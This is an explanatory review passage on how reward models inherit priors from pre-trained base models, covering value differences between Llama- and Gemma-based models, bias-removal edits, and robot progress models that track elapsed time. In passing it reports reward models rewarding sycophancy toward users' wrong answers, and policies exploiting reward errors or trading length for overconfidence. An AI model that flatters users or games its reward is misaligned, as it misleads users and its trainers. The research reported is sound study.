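| Target | The task's true reward | The original reward plus a style |

If the change of loss caused the stall, as Cao and colleagues believe, we wouldn't expect Marta and colleagues' model to stall, because its loss didn't change. A shortage of labels can't explain the stall, since the model that stalled had far more labels than the one that forgot. But it helps explain the forgetting, because a few hundred labels cover only a small part of what a robot can do.

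The experiments also differ in how the old reward relates to the target. In the style experiments, the old reward was part of what the teacher wanted, so protecting it was usually right. On the button task, Cao and colleagues' demonstration reward only approximated the true reward, so the new labels had to replace its scores wherever it was wrong.

Low-rank adaptation might not have helped the stalled model. The gradients for the added matrices $A$ and $B$ still pass through the old network's output, so the matrices barely train if that output is saturated. The separate correction network in a residual reward model doesn't have this problem.

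Either failure can leave a robot that doesn't press the button, so an engineer can't tell from the success rate alone which one occurred. It would help to test the reward model on two held-out sets of comparisons, one from the old task and one showing the new preference. A model that has stalled or over-regularised should still predict the old labels well but do badly on new ones that contradict its prior. A model that has forgotten the old task will do badly on the old labels, even if it fits the new ones it was trained on.

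## Values that language reward models inherit from their base models

An engineer who pre-trains a robot's reward model on ten old tasks can roughly predict what it will favour. Predicting this is much harder for a reward model built on a language model, because the language model was trained on a large part of the internet. Researchers have found that reward models built on different language models can inherit different values, even when trained on the same comparisons.

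### From language model to reward model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state. An output layer, the language head, turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, engineers usually replace the language head with a reward head, a small layer that outputs a single score. They then train this network on comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The formula and the loss are the same as for robots, but the model scores each answer as a whole instead of adding up scores for each step.

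The reward head starts with random weights, so the prior must come from the layers beneath it, which belong to the base language model. Those layers determine which answers have similar hidden states. If the hidden state for "freedom" is close to those for other things people praise, a label favouring one of those things will tend to raise the score of "freedom" too.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined what reward models favour by scoring every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested ten leading public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. The Llama models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and the Gemma models about 256,000.

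Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the models ranked the tokens.

A year later, much of the same team published a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026). They used a dictionary in which psychologists had sorted words into two groups. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. The team wrote 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. Scoring the whole vocabulary on every version would have taken too much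 computing, so this time they scored only 263 words from the dictionary and recorded the median rank of each group.

When prompted for the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when they were prompted for the worst thing. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the two families' averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random result from the family with the higher average would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time, so the two families' results overlap a great deal.

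The Llama-based models favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based models. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 2.33 agency words but still had more communion words, at 3.67.

A second dictionary, of five moral values, gave less consistent results. On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher on the positive prompts also ranked them higher on the negative ones. This looks more like a general tendency to score certain words highly than like a value.

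The public models differ in size as well as base model. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion.

### Tracing the difference to word probabilities

If the reward models inherited this difference, the base models should already show it. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B give to 82 of the dictionary's nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency words higher, while Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed on the negative prompts. Both the instruction-trained versions and the earlier versions with only pre-training showed this pattern, so instruction training can't be its only source.

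They also compared the two language models across the whole shared vocabulary, using a result from the theory of preference training. Suppose training starts from a model $\pi_1$ and maximises a reward $r$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from $\pi_1$. The best possible outcome is

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. Solving for the reward gives

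$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Any two language models therefore define the reward that would turn the first into the second.

Used directly, this log-ratio favours junk. Say Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 40% and Gemma gives it 5%. The log-ratio is about 2.1. A scrap of computer code to which Llama gives one chance in a billion and Gemma one in a trillion gets 6.9, though neither model would ever write it. Christian and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

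$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is Gemma's probability for the token and $q$ is Llama's. "Freedom" now gets about 0.47, and the scrap of code gets almost exactly zero. To check the measure, researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". When the prompt's formatting matched the formatting used in training, all ten words ranked highest on the measure.

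When 85,517 shared tokens were scored for the change from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models tested, which included Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size. The difference is therefore unlikely to be limited to small models, though all 21 comparisons used the same prompt and only these two words.

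### The same comparisons on different base models

A resemblance between base models and reward models doesn't prove that one caused the other. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own pairs of reward models, one built from Llama 3.2 3B and the other from Gemma 2 2B, with identical comparisons and settings within each pair. One pair learned from about 77,000 comparisons from the public Skywork dataset. The others learned from 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, Unified Feedback. Every run made two passes through its data.

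In the Skywork run, the researchers saved each model every 1,000 steps and scored its whole vocabulary on the original prompt. The gap between the two reward models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the next three, as the comparisons pulled the models toward each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

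The gap then stopped closing about a third of the way through training, when the ranks of both groups of words settled. Each step used 16 comparisons, so each model had trained on roughly 50,000 by then, less than one full pass through the dataset.

Larger datasets left a smaller gap between Llama and Gemma. Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes about 100,000 comparisons or more to remove most of the gap, and the choice of dataset mattered little. But runs with more comparisons also train for more steps. At two passes, 13,000 comparisons give about 1,600 steps, and 106,000 give about 13,000. Some of the reduction could come from the extra steps instead of the extra labels. The last 6,000 steps of the Skywork run hardly changed the gap, which is evidence against this explanation unless the learning rate was falling during the run.

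The estimate may not hold for other base models either. In an exploratory test, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. Its gap to the Llama-based model didn't narrow during training and may have widened. After 106,000 comparisons, the Qwen-based model still differed clearly from both others.

### How far the results reach

The inheritance is probably strongest for one-word answers. People rarely compare single words when they label a chatbot's answers, so the labels provide little information about such words and the prior largely determines their scores. In their earlier study, Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens and found similar patterns, which is some evidence that the results extend to longer text. Those answers were still much shorter than the paragraphs that a chatbot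 writes.

The training method may also have preserved the prior. All the controlled runs used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the base model's weights frozen, and a learning rate of 0.00001. According to *LoRA Primer*, a guide from Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers model training, low-rank adaptation typically needs a learning rate about ten times larger than full fine-tuning, and people often forget to raise it. A rate of 0.00001 is common for full fine-tuning, so it may have been too low for low-rank adaptation and, like early stopping, kept the models close to their starting points.

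*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* also found that the two methods change a model's weights in structurally different ways, so the figure of 100,000 comparisons may not apply to full fine-tuning. Repeating the runs with full fine-tuning and several learning rates would show whether it does. Low-rank training is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because the ten public reward models came from five developers with their own training methods.

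### Preserving the prior on purpose

Some developers deliberately keep a reward model close to its base. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from the problem that a new reward head has random weights. Early in training, its gradients can distort the hidden states and damage useful features. Their remedy is to keep the old language head next to the reward head and train both on the same hidden states:

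$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

$L_{\text{reward}}$ is the usual cross-entropy on comparisons. In the most reliable version, $L_{\text{text}}$ trains the language head to give a high probability to the answers people chose, so the hidden states must stay good enough for writing text.

With 40,000 comparisons and Gemma 2B as the base, the reward models picked the preferred answer this often:

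| Training method | Same kind of data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model frozen, only a new head trained | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuning with the language head kept | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The last two columns show results on unfamiliar prompts and answers. Keeping the language head raised accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, by 8.4 points, or by 6.4 points with ten times as many comparisons. Freezing the base model gave the worst results, so the features from pre-training were useful but not enough on their own.

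The method may preserve the base model's values along with its features. Christian and colleagues examined a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model that Yang's team had trained with this method on 632,000 comparisons and then trained in the ordinary way on Skywork. The two still differed strikingly on agency and communion, despite learning from about six times as many comparisons as the largest controlled run used. The extra loss is an obvious possible cause, but nobody has trained a matching pair without it on the same data. An engineer who adopts the method for its accuracy should probably check which of the base model's preferences the reward model inherits.

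### What happens in the trained chatbot

A chatbot's policy can inherit values from its own base model and, through the reward model, from the reward model's base model. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the first route in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, using a psychological model of polite speech. In a typical question, a person has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks how it tasted, and the language model chooses among eight replies such as "amazing" or "not amazing". From many such choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the language model puts on being informative, on making the listener feel good and on appearing to be a certain kind of speaker.

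One study trained reward models with every combination of two base models (Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B), two preference datasets and two training algorithms. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training. For every combination of dataset and algorithm, the Qwen-based model put more weight on information than the Llama-based model. The dataset affected both models but didn't make them converge.

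In half of these runs, the same Llama-based reward model scored both policies' answers, so the remaining differences in those runs must come from the policies' starting points. But both base models had already been through instruction training, so pre-training may not be the only cause.

Qwen's results also make it harder to attribute a general value to a base model. In the cake example, Qwen put less weight than Llama on making the listener feel good. But the Qwen-based reward model ranked words about relationships higher than the Llama-based one did, so someone who had seen only those one-word answers would probably have predicted the opposite. The two tests do measure different things, on models of different sizes.

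### When an inherited preference is an error

Neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a wrong answer. If two reward models learn from the same people and still disagree, at least one of them must misjudge what those people would choose. But both may fit every label perfectly and disagree only about things the labels don't cover. Christian and colleagues don't test whether this is what happened. To show that the preference is an error, someone would have to ask the labellers the same questions and find that the reward model departs from their answers in the direction of its base model.

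Some of these values can be checked against human judgments. In their earlier study, Christian and colleagues compared reward models' scores with votes on EloEverything, a website where volunteers choose between pairs of people, things and ideas. The scores broadly agreed with the votes, but the reward models systematically undervalued references to groups such as Black people, Jews and gay people. This undervaluation is much more clearly an error than a preference for freedom is. The researchers suspect that it comes not from pre-training but from the comparisons used to make chatbots harmless, in which such words often appear in offensive text.

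Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared reward models with human opinions on controversial topics and found that the models matched the views of several demographic groups poorly. A preference inherited from a base model could bring a reward model closer to one group's opinions and further from another's, so an engineer has to decide whose opinions to use as the reference before calling the preference a bias.

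### Shortcuts from the comparisons

More comparisons can weaken an inherited preference, but they bring biases of their own. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured what reward models take from two datasets of conversations between people and chatbots. For each dataset, they trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets, so that every comparison was in the training data 20 times and left out 5 times. They then calculated

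$$\text{memorisation} = \overline{P}(\text{correct} \mid \text{trained on it}) - \overline{P}(\text{correct} \mid \text{left out})$$

If models trained on a person's choice give it an average probability of 90%, and models trained without it give it 40%, the memorisation score is 50 points. The models trained on the choice have learned that label without learning a rule that would have predicted it.

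The strongest influence on the reward models in one dataset was which of 21 language models had written each answer. The reward models learned to favour the style of the popular language models and had to memorise the cases in which a person preferred a less popular one. In the other dataset, the reward models did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. These people didn't differ from the rest in their English or their topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment.

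The reward models also relied too heavily on simple rules, especially that longer answers and answers that comply with a request are better. When someone chose a short answer or a refusal, the models could memorise the label but still applied the old rule to new comparisons. If a user prefers brief answers, the reward model might therefore match all of her labels and still reward long answers to her next question.

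This resembles over-regularisation, but the source is uncertain. Verhoeven and colleagues used base models from a single family, so they can't tell whether a bias toward length came from pre-training or from the comparisons. Their analysis also finds associations, not causes, and the estimates are noisy because each comparison has only five held-out runs. The source matters little to whoever fine-tunes the reward model next, because both kinds of bias are then part of the prior.

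### Removing a known bias

Once engineers know about a bias, they can try to remove it without retraining. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, do this by editing the hidden state. To remove a length bias, they collect the hidden states for long and short versions of correct answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. They then subtract whatever part of a new hidden state $h$ lies along it:

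$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

On an older reward model, the method cut the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07. It also reduced a bias against expressions of uncertainty and, in three of the five reward models tested, a preference for answers in certain positions. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark fell by less than a point.

All five reward models showed sycophancy, the tendency to reward agreement with the user. They often preferred a user's wrong answer to a right one that they could otherwise identify. Removing the direction for agreement failed to fix this, because the direction also carried useful information and the models then rejected users' correct answers too. Three of the five shared a training procedure but had different base models. Of these, the one built on Llama 8B favored users' wrong answers 31% of the time, compared with 24% for Qwen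 8B and 43% for Qwen 0.6B, so size may matter more here than family.

Fein and colleagues didn't try to remove a preference for agency or communion. Such a preference seems more likely to resemble sycophancy than length bias, because warmth toward other people is often part of what makes an answer good.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tested another edit on a reward model that keeps its language head. Language models trained on that reward model's unedited judgements wrote longer answers with more paragraphs. In the study's examples, intervening on the neurons linked to these biases largely prevented this.

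Removing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a penalty on long answers. Average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also expressed more confidence. Its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

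Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably show whether a bias has gone or only moved, because the trained policy writes different answers from those in the test. They reviewed 30 published mitigations and found that none came with enough evidence to tell. They recommend using the edited reward model to train at least two different language models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. If the edit targeted a preference for communion, the check would also have to count agency words.

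## Robot reward models trained on large video collections

Many robot reward models now also get their prior from large pre-trained networks. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, and train it on videos of many robots doing many tasks. The resulting model can score tasks it has never seen, so a user may need few or no labels. But most training videos show robots succeeding at a steady pace, and the scores often track elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

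### From a video and an instruction to a score

These reward models take a video of the robot and an instruction such as "close the drawer". Unlike reward code written by a language model, they usually don't need measurements of where objects are. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods of this general kind, with many different outputs.

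*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that gives a whole attempt one score, from 1 for no success to 5 for perfect completion. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that gives each frame a progress score between 0 and 1 and estimates whether the task is finished. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the task done better. Both models build on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, and may inherit its preferences, as text reward models inherit those of their base models.

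### The elapsed-time shortcut

Labelling progress by hand in a million videos would cost far too much. Developers often assume instead that progress grows evenly over a successful demonstration, and give frame $t$ of a video with $T$ frames the label

$$p_t = \frac{t}{T}$$

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes time order as the most common source of automatic labels. However, a network can fit these labels without learning much about the task.

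Suppose every training video shows a robot closing a drawer at a steady speed in 10 seconds. After 5 seconds the drawer is half closed and the label is 0.5. A model that measures the drawer's position fits the labels perfectly, and so does one that only counts seconds. Now a new robot gets the drawer halfway, loses its grip at 5 seconds and pushes at the air until the attempt ends:

| Time | Drawer closed | Score from the drawer's position | Score from elapsed time |
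|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 s | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 s | 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If the robot's reward is the rise in its score, a clock-based score rewards the five seconds of pushing at the air as much as the five seconds of real work. The failed attempt earns the same total as a successful one, and the score would keep rising even if the drawer rolled open again. A robot that shoved the drawer shut in 2 seconds would finish with a score of only 0.2, so a clock-based score also penalises a quick, unusual route to the goal.

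Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. Where elapsed time didn't match the state of the task, most models' scores followed elapsed time, even though the models also use the images. The best models' final scores were still good enough to choose between whole attempts, but their frame-by-frame scores were less reliable. Frame-by-frame errors matter more when training a policy, because the policy can learn to exploit them.

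Stalls like the one in the example do happen. *Event2Reward* (2026) describes a real robot that has to put several objects in a box. The robot repeatedly fails to grasp a fork before succeeding, so a good progress score should stay flat during the failed attempts and then rise.

Relying on the current image alone causes a different error. *ProgressCompass* (2026) describes a task with eight button presses that look nearly identical. The reward model gives them all about the same score, although each press is a step forward. Supplying the missing context about the task cut the error of all five models tested by about four fifths. A reward model therefore needs a record of past events, not just of how long the video has been running.

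### How RoboReward makes failures out of successes

One remedy is to add failures to the training data. Most of RoboReward's videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million real-robot demonstrations, nearly all successful. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues took up to 1,200 demonstrations from each dataset in the collection, gave each demonstration a score of 5, and made failure examples from them in two ways.

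Each video was kept unchanged and paired with new instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and no success for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini described each video and planned the alternative instructions, a small Qwen model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini checked the resulting scores.

They also created failed examples by keeping the instruction but ending the video before the robot had finished. GPT-5 mini checked the scores for these examples too. They then added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' real successes and failures. The training set had 45,072 examples in total.

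Changing the instructions discourages the elapsed-time shortcut, because the same full-length video gets a 5 with one instruction and a 1 with another. Shortening the videos may reinforce it, since less time still means a lower score. Neither method produces a video of a robot that stalls or drops something while attempting the right task. This may be why Liang, Lin and colleagues found RoboReward good at filtering finished attempts but the worst at detecting lost progress. However, its developers designed it to score whole attempts.

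### The benchmark of 22 models

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues then compared 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos whose scores a person had checked. They report the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores. If all five scores were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

| Model | Mean error, all subsets | Mean error, RoboArena |
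|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion, without the extra training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion (last place) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

Newer models have replaced most of these, but the table still shows that a small model with the right training could beat much larger ones. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage because it helped make and check many of the labels, and the human checkers could see its reasoning. That can't fully explain its results, though, because it also beat GPT-5 on RoboArena, where people gave the scores.

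Errors vary widely between subsets, which come from different robots and laboratories, so a user can't assume that a good average applies to her own robot. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one set of household tasks but 1.366 on a set of tabletop tasks with another robot. Gemini 3 Pro's ranged from 0.37 for picking up and placing objects to 1.491 for pushing and turning objects without grasping them. Even the best RoboReward model had an error of 1.394 on a two-armed robot handling towels. If the scores were evenly spread, always answering 3 would give a smaller error.

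The made-up failures also helped much less on real ones. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues retrained the smaller model without them:

| Training data | Mean error, all subsets | Mean error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without shortened videos or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

They conclude that RoboArena's failures, which come from a single type of robot, are too narrow on their own. That is reasonable, but most of the other subsets test the same kinds of made-up failure that were added to the training data, so a large gain on those subsets is unsurprising. Adding the made-up failures made almost no difference on RoboArena, which supplies over a third of the test videos but only about a twentieth of the overall score, because every subset has equal weight.

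The reward model was still useful on a real robot arm. A policy that opened a drawer in 10% of attempts reached 80% after training on RoboReward's scores, compared with 45% using Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 90% using a person to judge each attempt. For moving a toy monkey onto a towel, the policy started at 5% and reached 50% with RoboReward, 10% with Gemini and 75% with a person. Each figure comes from 20 attempts. Gemini sometimes made obvious mistakes, such as giving 5 out of 5 to a robot that had collapsed beside a closed drawer.

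### Robometer and comparisons between whole attempts

A failed attempt has no obvious progress label for each frame, but it is easy to say that it was worse than a successful one. Robometer uses this to learn from failures that nobody has scored. Its training data contains more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, plus videos of people. Successful demonstrations get the usual time-based labels, and the program adds three kinds of comparison:

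- A successful attempt beats a failed one at the same task, and more progress beats less.
- An attempt at the task in the instruction beats an attempt at a different task.
- A video that plays forward beats one that runs partly or wholly backward, as if the robot were undoing its work.

The program takes eight frames from each video, so the model can't use length to pick the winner. Unlike the comparisons in PEBBLE, these need no labeller, because the way the program builds each pair determines the winner.

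Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions, some of them showing three types of robot that the training data lacked. The table shows what each part of the training added. Time correlation measures how steadily the scores rise during successful videos. Ranking measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how well the final scores order failed, mediocre and successful attempts. Without ties, a ranking score of 0.64 means 82% of pairs are in the right order.

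| Training | Time correlation | Ranking | Final score, success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The full model is far better at telling success from failure, but its time correlation is almost the same. A model that only tracked elapsed time would score a perfect 1 on this measure, so a high score is little evidence that a model has avoided the shortcut. Training on progress labels alone gave successful attempts an average final score only 0.08 higher than failed ones, which would be a weak signal for a policy.

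RoboReward's two models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the ranking test. When Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, it scored 0.55, so both the training method and the larger dataset seem to have helped. The pre-trained vision-language model mattered even more, since a smaller network without one scored 0.01 despite training on the same million recordings.

The model with better rankings also trained better policies. Starting from a policy that succeeded 20% of the time, a real robot reached 85% on a one-stage task with Robometer's scores and 55% with RoboReward's. On a two-stage task, it reached 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward, which often gave the maximum score when the robot moved the wrong object.

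In one example, Robometer's score fell sharply when a robot dropped a marker, while RoboReward's stayed high. The backward videos may have helped, but they are an imperfect substitute for real accidents because, as Liang, Lin and colleagues note, a dropped object falls while time runs forward. A model could learn to recognise backward motion without learning what a drop looks like.

### Fine-tuning on a new domain

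A general reward model can also be a starting point for a narrower one. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026) argues for single-task models because broad training doesn't guarantee accurate scores even on familiar procedures.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on 11,000 recordings of robot failures and corrections. They did the same with the Qwen model underneath it, which had no robot reward training:

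| Model | Time correlation | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer before fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Robometer, low-rank adaptation | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Robometer, full fine-tuning | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, low-rank adaptation | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Qwen, full fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.10 |

Robometer's pre-training helped here, and low-rank adaptation worked about as well as full fine-tuning. Qwen learned to score later frames higher but barely learned to separate success from failure, a pattern that closely resembles the elapsed-time shortcut. These results don't show how Robometer would respond to a few dozen labels that contradict its training.

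Fine-tuning can also damage a model's ability to spot failures. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Observer to Active Critic*, trained a vision-language model to reason in writing about a video and then estimate progress. They first used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and then reinforcement learning, which rewards accurate estimates. They report progress accuracy on a scale up to 100, including for a humanoid robot that was absent from the training data, and the percentage of correct answers on a separate failure test:

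| Training | Progress accuracy, average | Progress accuracy, new humanoid | Failure test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 48.1 | 57.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.4 | 67.3 | 51.0% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 76.7 | 52.1 | 63.0% |
| Both | 85.3 | 72.3 | 67.0% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning mainly overfits to the training distribution. The failure test supports this conclusion, and they suggest that the model copied the form of the example reasoning instead of working through the new videos. The progress results fit less well, because supervised fine-tuning improved accuracy on every unseen task and on the new robot, where it did much better than reinforcement learning alone. A safer conclusion is that a model can get better at estimating progress while getting worse at detecting failure.

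### Local adaptation and calibration in FIERCE

Progress and the chance of success can also move in opposite directions during an attempt. Pushing a crooked plug toward its socket looks like progress but may jam it. Pulling the plug back to straighten it can help, even though it looks like a setback. *FIERCE* (Tan, Tu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a model with two outputs, one for progress so far and one for the risk that the attempt will fail if the robot takes a proposed action. The policy earns reward for progress and for finishing the task, and loses reward for risky actions.

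The model first trains on many tasks, including Robometer's data. The program then adapts it to one task with low-rank adaptation, using the robot's own successes and failures, and keeps updating it as the policy improves. It also calibrates the risk scores on separate local data. If $\ell$ is the raw score, a standard calibration of this kind gives

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell/\tau + b)}}$$

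where the program fits the temperature $\tau$ and the bias $b$. This can correct scores that are too high or too extreme. As long as $\tau$ is positive, it can't change which of two actions gets the higher risk, so calibration alone can't reverse a prior that ranks them wrongly. The low-rank weights have to do that.

After 300 practice attempts per task on a real arm, the policies succeeded this often:

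| Version | Peg in hole | Stacking cups |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91% | 93% |
| Reward model frozen after the first adaptation | 83% | 89% |
| No initial adaptation | 77% | 85% |
| No general training | 74% | 81% |

Both the broad training and the local data seem to matter. But each figure comes from a single training run, and Tan and colleagues didn't test the calibration separately. The adaptation also used records of whether the task had succeeded, so it taught the model about the task, not how a particular user wants it done.

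### Spending labels where the pre-trained scores are doubtful

ROVED, a method from Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, does use comparisons. It starts from LIV, a smaller pre-trained network that measures how well an image matches an instruction. After an initial batch of 250 labels from the teacher, which may be a person or a larger model, the program works as follows:

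1. LIV scores every image in two segments, and the program labels the segment with the higher total as the better one.
2. A separate reward model predicts the preference for the same pair.
3. If the prediction agrees well enough with LIV's label, the program keeps the label.
4. If the reward model gives LIV's label less than one chance in 1,000, the program reverses it.
5. The program sends some of the remaining pairs to the teacher. The answers train both the reward model and a few new layers on top of LIV, whose original weights stay frozen.

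On eight Meta-World tasks, ROVED generally matched PEBBLE with half as many labels from the teacher, and with 80% fewer for opening a drawer. The new layers also transferred between tasks. After training on opening a door or closing a window, ROVED needed 75% to 90% fewer labels than PEBBLE for opening a drawer or a window. Training on closing a window helped with opening one, which is encouraging because the goals are opposites. The instruction presumably helps by specifying to the network which goal the user wants.

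Adapting LIV was important. When Ghosh and colleagues left it unchanged, the policy improved at first and then got worse as LIV continued to produce uncorrected labels. Even so, ROVED's initial batch contained more labels than STAR was allowed in total for learning to press a button.

ROVED could miss a new preference for the same reason as an ensemble with shared pre-training. If LIV and the reward model both score the handle well above the shove, the program never sends that pair to the user. The initial 250 labels could prevent this if some of them include a shove. Otherwise, sending the user a few pairs on which the two models agree would guard against it with little extra labeling.

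### Whether anyone has measured failure to fit a new preference

None of these studies measures whether a pre-trained robot reward model fails to fit a person's new preference. RoboReward and Robometer report errors on unseen tasks, robots and scenes. FIERCE and ROVED measure how often a policy completes a task. A reward model could do well on all of these measures and still fail to fit the preference of a user who wants the same task done differently.

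Tian and colleagues, cited by Liang, Lin and colleagues, found that learned reward models gave too much reward to unsafe or superficially correct behaviour that people rejected. This is the closest evidence, but it doesn't show whether new labels could correct the models' mismatch with human judgement.

Some of these models can't score one successful method above another. RoboReward scores only the final state, so closing a door by its handle and shoving it shut should both get a 5. Robometer's time-based labels likewise end at 1 for every successful demonstration. Its comparison output could in principle rank the shove higher, but its training pairs are ranked by success, progress and following the instruction, not by a user's taste.

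A direct test would compare two ways of completing the same task, one common in the training videos and one rare. People who prefer the rare way would label comparisons, and researchers would record how many labeled comparisons the adapted model needs before it scores the rare way higher. Giving the same labels to a model that was not trained on the robot videos would show whether the prior caused any delay.
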